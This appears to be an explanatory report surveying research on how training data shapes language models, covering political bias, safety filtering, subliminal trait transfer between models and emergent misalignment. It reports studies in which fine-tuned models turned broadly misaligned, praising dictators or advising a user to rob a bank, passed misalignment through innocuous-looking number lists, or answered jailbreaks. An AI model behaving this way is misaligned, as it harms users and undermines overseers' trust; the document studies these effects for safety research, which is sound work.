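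*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political views expressed by three families of open models with those in their training data. About 5 per cent of the sampled pretraining documents leaned left or right. In every dataset, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in pretraining and by more than 6 to 1 in one set of example conversations. The team put 239 policy statements to the models, such as a proposal for free childcare, and compared the answers with the balance of opinion in the data on eight issues. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

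That number is limited evidence, because each correlation rests on eight issues and the one for Pythia was not statistically significant. The four pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result does not establish that the data caused the stances.

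*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. It placed three base models on a scale built from American survey data, and almost all the results fell close to the political centre. The post-trained versions had a clear partisan lean, which the paper attributes mainly to post-training. The two findings may be compatible, because a correlation across issues measures the pattern of a model's answers, not their strength. Ceron and colleagues also found that base models answer inconsistently, and inconsistent answers average out near the centre even if the model leans slightly one way on each issue.

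Post-training can add political content to what a model writes, but it can also keep the model from expressing partisan content that it still represents internally. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) steered a base model and its post-trained version along the same partisan directions in their internal activity. The base model began writing progressive advocacy, for example, while the post-trained version kept writing balanced text, even though its internal partisan score had moved by the same amount. In Tam's experiment on Llama, similar steering did change what a post-trained model wrote, which suggests that resistance to steering varies between models or steering methods.

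To learn whether political text causes a political lean, researchers have to change the text a model is trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that earlier attempts to train models towards particular opinions, including work by Feng and colleagues in 2023, show that such training can shift a model's leaning slightly. More recent experiments have found larger shifts.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, fine-tuned copies of the same models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its Grok model. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. The researchers then had each copy debate simulated users with different politics and recorded how often it accepted their arguments. An 8-billion-weight model trained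 on Wikipedia accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-leaning users. The copy trained on Grokipedia accepted arguments from right-leaning users 1.2 points more often. For a 32-billion-weight model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia.

This result comes closer to showing a disposition than a questionnaire would, because the training articles contained no debates, yet they affected how the models treated people in an argument. But the two encyclopedias differ in facts and sources as well as attitudes, and Grokipedia is not ordinary human writing. The models were also trained on these articles last, and recent text may have an unusually strong influence.

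The best experiment on text that people wrote is by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They took Llama 2, in its 13-billion-weight version, which had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted;
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the first set by topic and date;
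- general web text in Chinese, with documents like those in the first two sets removed.

Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. The researchers asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China and judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. A version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave more favourable answers nearly 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had a similar but weaker effect.

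The original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web documents both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on unscripted state news called the country's system a hybrid, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

Both sets of news covered similar subjects on similar dates, so the extra effect of the scripted articles presumably came from how the government told the news, including its choice of details, its emphasis and its praise. But the experiment cannot separate an attitude from the facts chosen to support it, and in political writing the two may not be separable. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

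Waight and colleagues found signs of the same influence in commercial models. When research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, they judged it more favourable about half the time. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models were more favourable to governments in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons are correlations, and censorship or sincere local opinion could contribute to them.

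Text with this influence does not have to come from an official site. Waight and colleagues found wording from state-coordinated media in 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in a large open training set, and in up to 24 per cent of those mentioning certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere, and a model trained on them cannot reliably trace the shared wording on thousands of pages to a single source.

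Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a great deal of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. A government can meet all of these conditions, whereas someone who writes a single memoir in English meets none of them.

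## What changes when text is removed from the training data

Most leading developers remove some text from their training data for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). This filtering offers a test of whether facts, style and values are separate in writing. If they are, a developer should be able to delete one and keep the others. In the bridge memoir, someone could cut facts such as the year and the length of the detour. Cutting the last sentence, which declares that the father was right, would not remove the narrator's admiration, because the choice of details already conveys it.

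### How a filter works

The simplest filter is a word list. A program discards any sentence or document that contains a listed word. A *classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a passage is unwanted. The developer sets a threshold above which passages are removed. A lower threshold catches more unwanted text but also removes more harmless text.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds. Some developers block whole websites, for example, and others keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or another trusted source. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention any filter for harmful text.

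Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples of web text and counted the removed sentences that named identifiable people. The word list used to filter C4, a web dataset, removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3 per cent of those mentioning Western men. The other word list and the classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women too, while two filters that selected for quality removed more mentions of men. Any word list also treats an insult and a newspaper report of it alike, and lets through an essay that recommends cruelty in polite language.

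A filter can work on parts of a document. In *loss masking*, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's context but don't count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In *token removal*, the developer also replaces each unwanted token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

### Removing knowledge

Filters have worked best on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used published science that is harmless in itself. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, which produced a list of about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. The stricter filter discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, or 8.42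 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which restored nearly half of them.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The team tested the models' knowledge with a standard set of multiple-choice questions. A model could score 46 per cent on these by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other school and university subjects and on common-sense reasoning did not noticeably fall.

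Anthropic ran a similar experiment, using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to chance, fell by 33 per cent and that the model kept its useful abilities.

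To test how precisely training data can be filtered, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting single tokens. Models can learn from very short stretches of text. GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from occasional French sentences in English web pages. To catch every such sentence, a document filter has to discard a lot of unrelated text.

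Labelling single tokens is hard because the medical content of a phrase like "insert the catheter" is spread across the whole phrase. Rathi and Radford identified medical tokens by the internal features they activated in another model, extended the label to neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on the result. They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on the filtered text.

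The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but did not affect scores in subjects further from medicine.

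These results are good evidence that a developer can remove a body of facts and keep most of the rest. Those facts came with a specialised vocabulary, and most of them appeared in a small share of documents. Filtering out the closure of the bridge at Harlow Mill would be just as easy. It is less clear what text a filter should look for to remove the narrator's respect for caution.

### Removing facts, style and hostility

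An older experiment happened to try something close to all three. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models (124 million weights) to avoid offensive comments, personal details such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. Phone numbers are facts, and code layout is style. An offensive comment usually expresses an attitude, although software that scores toxicity responds largely to rude wording.

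The team compared ordinary training with several alternatives. One dropped the worst-scoring documents. Another, *conditional training*, kept every document but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. The team then put the "good" marker at the start of the trained model's input.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style. But for personal details and code style, filtering moved the model's predictions further from a much stronger model's than any other method did, which Korbak and colleagues took as a loss of general ability. This measure may overstate the loss, because the filtered model matched the ordinary one on a test of working code.

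Another advantage of the markers, beyond the scores, is that a model trained with them still learns what offensive writing looks like and learns to keep it apart from the rest. By contrast, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic documents made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality also made them worse at identifying toxic text, and it made them produce more of it.

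### Why adding text can work better than deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting text with several ways of adding text. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections. Every model then had the same kind of safety training, followed by some ordinary training on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with after this final stage.

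| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, with rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| As above, with dialogues refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| As above, with articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Deleting everything but the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that a filter this strict also removes much of what a model might learn about war, crime or illness. The five-point gap is also small. The improvement from the added text is larger and grows at each step.

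Of the methods in these studies, rewriting comes closest to separating the layers of a text. One original was a web page with a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why people did such things. This version keeps the historical fact but almost none of the wording. It also condemns the lynching, which the original page did not do. That page was mostly a caption and an invitation to comment. The rewriting model had instructions to explain the risks in harmful text, so the change in attitude was intended.

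Models trained with all of these additions did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as models trained on the raw text, so most of the facts seem to have survived. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the same idea to harsher material, using a language model to rewrite exchanges from a notoriously racist discussion board to remove the abuse and keep any useful knowledge of the world.

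Maini and colleagues got their lowest figure, about 8 per cent, by scattering a warning tag through unsafe passages in the pretraining data. When generating text, they avoided continuations that made the tag likely. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the figure was about 30 per cent. As in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, the model did better when it learned the difference between acceptable and unacceptable text from the start.

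Deletion does so little partly because of how the loss works. The loss is a sum over tokens, and deleting a passage removes its tokens from that sum but adds nothing to make similar writing less probable. The model's behavior on the subject then depends on how it generalizes from the remaining text. Adding a passage adds terms to the sum, each of which makes a particular response more probable. A developer who wants the model to refuse a request therefore gets more from adding a thousand examples of refusal than from removing a thousand examples of compliance.

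Tice and colleagues found the same pattern. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices much more than their filter did, and using both methods on one model worked about as well as adding the documents alone.

Their unfiltered model was built on the one that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for the biology experiment, and the two teams' filters flagged similar shares of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology to chance on the harder test, while the other team's filter partly changed a tendency. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the difficulty depends on what the developers were trying to remove, not on how much they deleted. Minder and colleagues' filtered model likewise kept the same top priorities as their standard one.

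### Whether a model has to read a view to reject it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added hostile text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from zero to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice.

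The models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text when no correction was applied, but they were also easier to correct. The next table compares the clean model with the version whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan text, on prompts about minority groups. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
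| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the activations | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering of the activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here means pushing the model's activations away from a direction that tracks toxicity, much as with persona vectors. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at equal strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. But even with weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, and it had a lower loss on ordinary web text (2.65 against 2.88).

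The explanation that Li and colleagues propose concerns how a model stores what it learns. A network has to represent more features of text than it has separate dimensions for, so the directions for different features overlap. The team measured the overlap like this:

entanglement of a feature = the largest |v · w| over all other features

Here v is the feature's direction and w is another feature's direction, both of length 1. A value near 0 means a developer can change the feature without disturbing the rest, and a value near 1 means at least one other feature will change with it. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As the team added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average.

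Toxicity is rare in clean web text, so the direction that represents it in a model may also represent unrelated things. Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average, so the model trained only on clean text could recognise most toxic text too. Even filtered web pages contain arguments, reported insults and novels with unpleasant characters. The benefit of adding 4chan text shrank when its share rose much above 10 per cent. The best share could be quite different for a larger model, or for an attitude subtler than open abuse.

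One of Rathi and Radford's results seems to point the other way. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal had never read about medicine before this, yet it refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing more of the ordinary ones.

Their explanation is that refusing medicine only requires a model to detect unfamiliar words. In support of this, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology text from infectious disease text, since both were equally unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar words does not help with hostility, because insults use words that also appear in friendly conversation. To reject an attitude, a model therefore has to distinguish it from others expressed in the same words, whereas it can learn to avoid a subject from vocabulary alone.

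A model may not need to read the attitude's supporters to do so. The refusals and moral articles in *Safety Pretraining* presented harmful requests from a critic's point of view, and they worked well. None of these studies compared a model that had read a hateful forum with one that had read only good descriptions of it, so the value of first-hand exposure remains uncertain.

### What the remaining text still teaches

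O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that, in general, filtering can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any precise piece of knowledge, so they suggest a model can acquire it from almost anywhere. This fits the inheritance tax example, where a writer's politics affected ordinary word choices.

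A model can also learn knowledge that a filter removed if it can infer it from the remaining text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented facts about which drugs cause which effects. Each sentence went from drug to effect or from effect to drug, and the effect was either harmless or harmful. They counted a sentence as unsafe only if it started from a harmful effect and named a drug that causes it. The other three kinds of sentence contain information a patient might need.

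Researchers trained small models from scratch on different versions of the same text. After they removed every unsafe sentence, jailbreaks still got the forbidden answers 30.6 per cent of the time. The model had learned from the harmless examples how to reverse a statement, and it reversed the dangerous ones too. When they rewrote the unsafe sentences as warnings instead, the rate was 43 per cent. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

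The best result came from keeping the safe text and adding a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage. The jailbreaks then worked 7.6 per cent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 75 per cent. A toy world with a single rule for safety is far simpler than moral writing, but the experiment shows that a model can still learn something after every statement of it has been removed from the training data.

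Deleting text can keep a model from learning a trait when the developer knows exactly where that trait appears in the training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted an undesirable trait in a small part of a post-training dataset and built a detector for it from separate examples. Masking individual tokens was one of several methods that kept the model from learning the trait. Developers usually face a harder problem, since these researchers had chosen the trait themselves.

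Filtering by content has made less difference with ordinary data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filters on a real set of chat conversations used to fine-tune GPT-4.1. Without a filter, the model's score on an automated test of misaligned behaviour rose by 0.13. A classifier that judged content reduced the rise to 0.12, and a filter that also used forecasts of how the data would change the model reduced it to 0.09. But deleting half of the data at random produced a rise of 0.21, so the differences between the filters may be partly due to chance.

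*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a clearer failure of filtering. The researchers started with synthetic records of an AI agent carrying out tasks, including some records written by a model that was behaving adversarially. They removed the harmful actions and trained a model on what was left. It became misaligned just as often as a model trained on the unfiltered records.

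## Traits learned from text that does not state them

A model can evidently learn to misbehave from text even after a filter has removed the harmful parts. Two fine-tuning findings are even harder to describe as absorbing expressed values. In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a preference from lists of numbers, and in *emergent misalignment*, a model becomes generally hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice about cars.

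### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues turned a model into a *teacher* by fine-tuning it or by telling it that it loved owls. The teacher then wrote number sequences such as "285, 574, 384". The team removed any reference to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining sequences. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before this training. The method also worked for other animals and for trees, and with code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

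The researchers could not reliably detect the preference for owls in the numbers by reading many examples, asking language models to classify them, or showing them to a model in its prompt instead of training on them. The preference also did not transfer to students built on a different base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a reference to owls, another model should have been able to learn the preference too.

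In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 outputs from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9 per cent of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. Training raised the share to as much as 50.4 per cent with Qwen's standard system prompt, and to 97.9 per cent with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. Some of this increase may reflect a higher probability of the word "wolf" rather than a preference for wolves. A reader who repeated the owl experiment found that the student also became slightly more likely to name the owl as its least favourite animal. But Nief and colleagues also saw students of a teacher with a preference for cats write "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which goes beyond favouring a single word.

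The likely explanation is that a network has accidental connections between unrelated things. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, contrasted these with meaningful connections, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it, which should blur meaningful connections and create more accidental ones. The noise strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. In earlier experiments they cite, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect.

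*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the transfer to a single direction in the model's activations, much like a persona vector. Telling the teacher that it loves owls shifts its activations along this direction, which makes it talk about owls when animals come up and slightly changes which digits it picks. A student that learns to pick the same digits learns the same shift, so it also starts talking about owls. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. If the student is a different model, the same digits are associated with a different direction, so it learns nothing about owls.

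### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Its tendency to name owls is u + v, and its tendency to write the digit 7 is 2u − v. If training the teacher to name owls more often raises both weights by 0.1, its owl tendency rises by 0.2 and, as a side effect, its digit tendency rises by 0.1.

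The student starts from the old weights and learns only to match the digit. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the digit, so it raises u by 0.04 and lowers v by 0.02. The digit tendency rises by the required 0.1, and the owl tendency rises by 0.02, a tenth of the teacher's gain. If the model's owl tendency were v − u instead, the same step would lower that tendency by 0.06.

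The general argument has the same form. Write Δ_T for the teacher's small change in weights and J for the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by about J Δ_T. A student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes the step

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the two changes together gives

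Δ_S · Δ_T = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step lowered its loss on the text about owls, so the student's step cannot raise that loss, whatever outputs the student trained on.

One critic replied that this explains very little, because the theorem allows the product to be zero or nearly so. Before the experiments, most people would have guessed that training on numbers moves a model at right angles to anything about owls, and the theorem does not explain why the connection is strong enough to notice. One author agreed that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results. But it does rule out half of the possible outcomes, those in which the student ends up further from the teacher. Two leading AI models of the time, given a description of the set-up, wrongly answered that this could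 happen.

The theorem's assumptions also differ considerably from the conditions of the experiments. The theorem covers a teacher and a student that each take a single training step, with the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. In the language experiments, the students took many steps on sampled text that the team had filtered. An experiment with a small image classifier matched the assumptions more closely. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any pictures of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the ten digits.

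### A fragile channel

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's *rank* determines how complicated a change it can make. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker above and below them, and absent when the team trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. It is unclear whether training all the weights always prevents the effect, because the most consistent results in the original experiments came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

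The prompt also matters. The student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time when tested without it. Results for other models conflict. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got some students based on it to name the target animal almost every time. An effect this sensitive to its settings is probably not a major way for models to acquire values, but it does show that training text can pass on a trait without expressing it in any way a reader would recognise.

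A related effect does not need a shared base model. *Logit-linear selection*, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from existing preference pairs and asks how much an instruction to have some trait changes a teacher's preference for the better reply:

score of a pair = preference with the instruction − preference without it

Here "preference" is the log probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used such scores to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. Training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on random pairs did. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but they can pass it on to student models of a different kind from the teacher. The teacher wrote none of this text, and the students picked up the trait from which pairs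 the researchers kept, much as the bridge memoir conveys admiration for the father through what its author chose to tell.

### Bad code and the person who would write it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

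The most informative part of the experiment was a control in which the team presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course. Models trained on this version largely stayed aligned. Supplying insecure code for a class suggests that the writer is teaching, whereas putting it in a customer's program without mentioning the flaw suggests carelessness or malice.

Harmless content can also imply something bad about its writer. In Woodruff (2025), *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, several models became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, and further tests showed that the unpopularity was the cause. The tastes were expressed attitudes, but not the ones the models acquired. A plausible explanation is that people who declare strange tastes in the training text also tend to be contrary in other ways.

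*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) extended the result to bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, whatever the subject, while training on the correct ones did not. After learning bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. A possible explanation is that a subtle error implies the writer means to deceive, while an absurd one may be a joke.

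### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each with its own direction. Their method had four steps:

1. Run the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their activity rose.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose the most, out of 2.1 million.
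3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether it cures them.
4. Look up the ordinary text that activates the strongest features.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were active on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Increasing the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every aligned model in the study from every misaligned one.

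Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these characters in pretraining. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. Strengthening the character also brings out its other habits. The persona selection model uses the same reasoning.

The team also saw general misalignment after reinforcement learning, in which a reasoning model wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the wrong ones. The model had no bad advice written by a human or another model to imitate. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the team concluded that general misalignment must be easy to specify, probably because the model already represents it. While reasoning, some of the models named their new character, for example as a "bad boy persona".

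Nadaf tested the explanation on Qwen2.5-14B by running the same response through the model twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf blocked the activation directions shared across these topics throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But blocking the shared directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so the test does not show that broad misalignment can be prevented on its own.

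### How secure the explanation is

Much of this argument depends on the security course control, which did not hold up well in Nadaf's model. In the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. But by the end of training, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for those trained on plain insecure code. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat also pushed the model towards misalignment more than insecure code did. Stated purpose seems to have some effect on what a model learns, but in a model of this size other features of the data can outweigh it.

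*Inoculation prompting*, the method behind the prompts that kept reward hacking from spreading, provides separate evidence that purpose matters. During training, the prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and the model then shows less of it when the prompt is removed. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), this works only if the prompt's meaning fits the trait. The paper's explanation is that if the prompt already makes the trait likely, the training examples are less surprising and put less pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation does not mention writers, but both it and the account based on writers predict that the same reply will teach different things after different requests.

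Another explanation is that gradient descent may make a model harmful in general because that is a simpler change than making it harmful on one subject. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This is compatible with the persona account, since a ready-made character would be one reason the general change is simple. The paper also mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, so any explanation that makes it seem obvious deserves some suspicion.

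Misaligned models are not always consistent characters. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. The second group could still be playing a harmful character that sincerely believes it is a good assistant, but the persona account is less useful if it can fit either result.

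Misalignment is also hard to measure. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that aligned examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore GPT-4o, and it would be useful to check whether length contributed to that result.

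### What this means for "absorbing expressed values"

Insecure code could perhaps count as expressing a value, because expressed values include attitudes that a text displays, and a reader who knew what the customer had asked for might see contempt in the reply. But that attitude depends on the request as much as on the code. A reader who saw only the code could not tell whether a saboteur or a teacher wrote it. The model also acquires traits that the reply does not display, such as admiration for dictators. Its earlier training connects that admiration to contempt for a customer's security.

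Nothing in the numbers would let a reader infer a love of owls, and only a copy of the same network can pick up the trait from them. So a model can learn a trait from text that expresses no value, and it can learn different traits from the same wording. "Absorbing expressed values" is therefore a poor description of how training changes a model's dispositions. When the text does have a meaning, it is more accurate to say that the model learns what sort of writer would have produced it in that situation.

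This also limits what a developer can achieve by checking the text. A reviewer looking for bad opinions would pass the subtly wrong car advice, and even an expert mechanic who caught the errors would have no reason to expect a model trained on it to give advice about robbing banks.

### From fine-tuning to human writing

Subliminal learning in its original form should matter little for books and articles. Human authors share no weights with the model, so their word choices cannot carry patterns specific to its network. Pretraining also starts from random weights and changes all of them. Even the synthetic text that developers now add to pretraining comes from models with different initial weights. The risk is greater in post-training, where a developer may train a model on the outputs of a closely related model, or use a model with an unwanted trait to help choose preference data.

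Emergent misalignment seems to depend indirectly on human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind it. They found fan-site pages about villains, stories of domination and control, and blogs and opinion posts on moral or political subjects. The features for sarcasm responded to documents on many topics that shared only a mocking tone. Style may therefore contribute to a persona that later affects how a model behaves.

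The team then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment by themselves. They turned the documents into replies to invented user questions, in one version by tidying the human text and in another by having GPT-4o mini write a new reply based on it. The table gives the results for Gemma 3, the largest model they tested, and includes the model-written medical advice from their earlier tests for comparison.

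| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice written by a model | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Human-written documents, tidied | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New replies that a model based on the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Training on the human text mostly made the model incoherent. Training on new replies based on randomly chosen documents produced misaligned answers only 4.0 per cent of the time. The content of the selected documents therefore did matter, but only after a model had turned it into an assistant's reply. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the model's phrasing made the difference, because they had no human-written replies in that format. They note that every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment came from a language model. Wang and colleagues had seen misalignment after training on ordinary human data only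 when the model was also becoming slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned.

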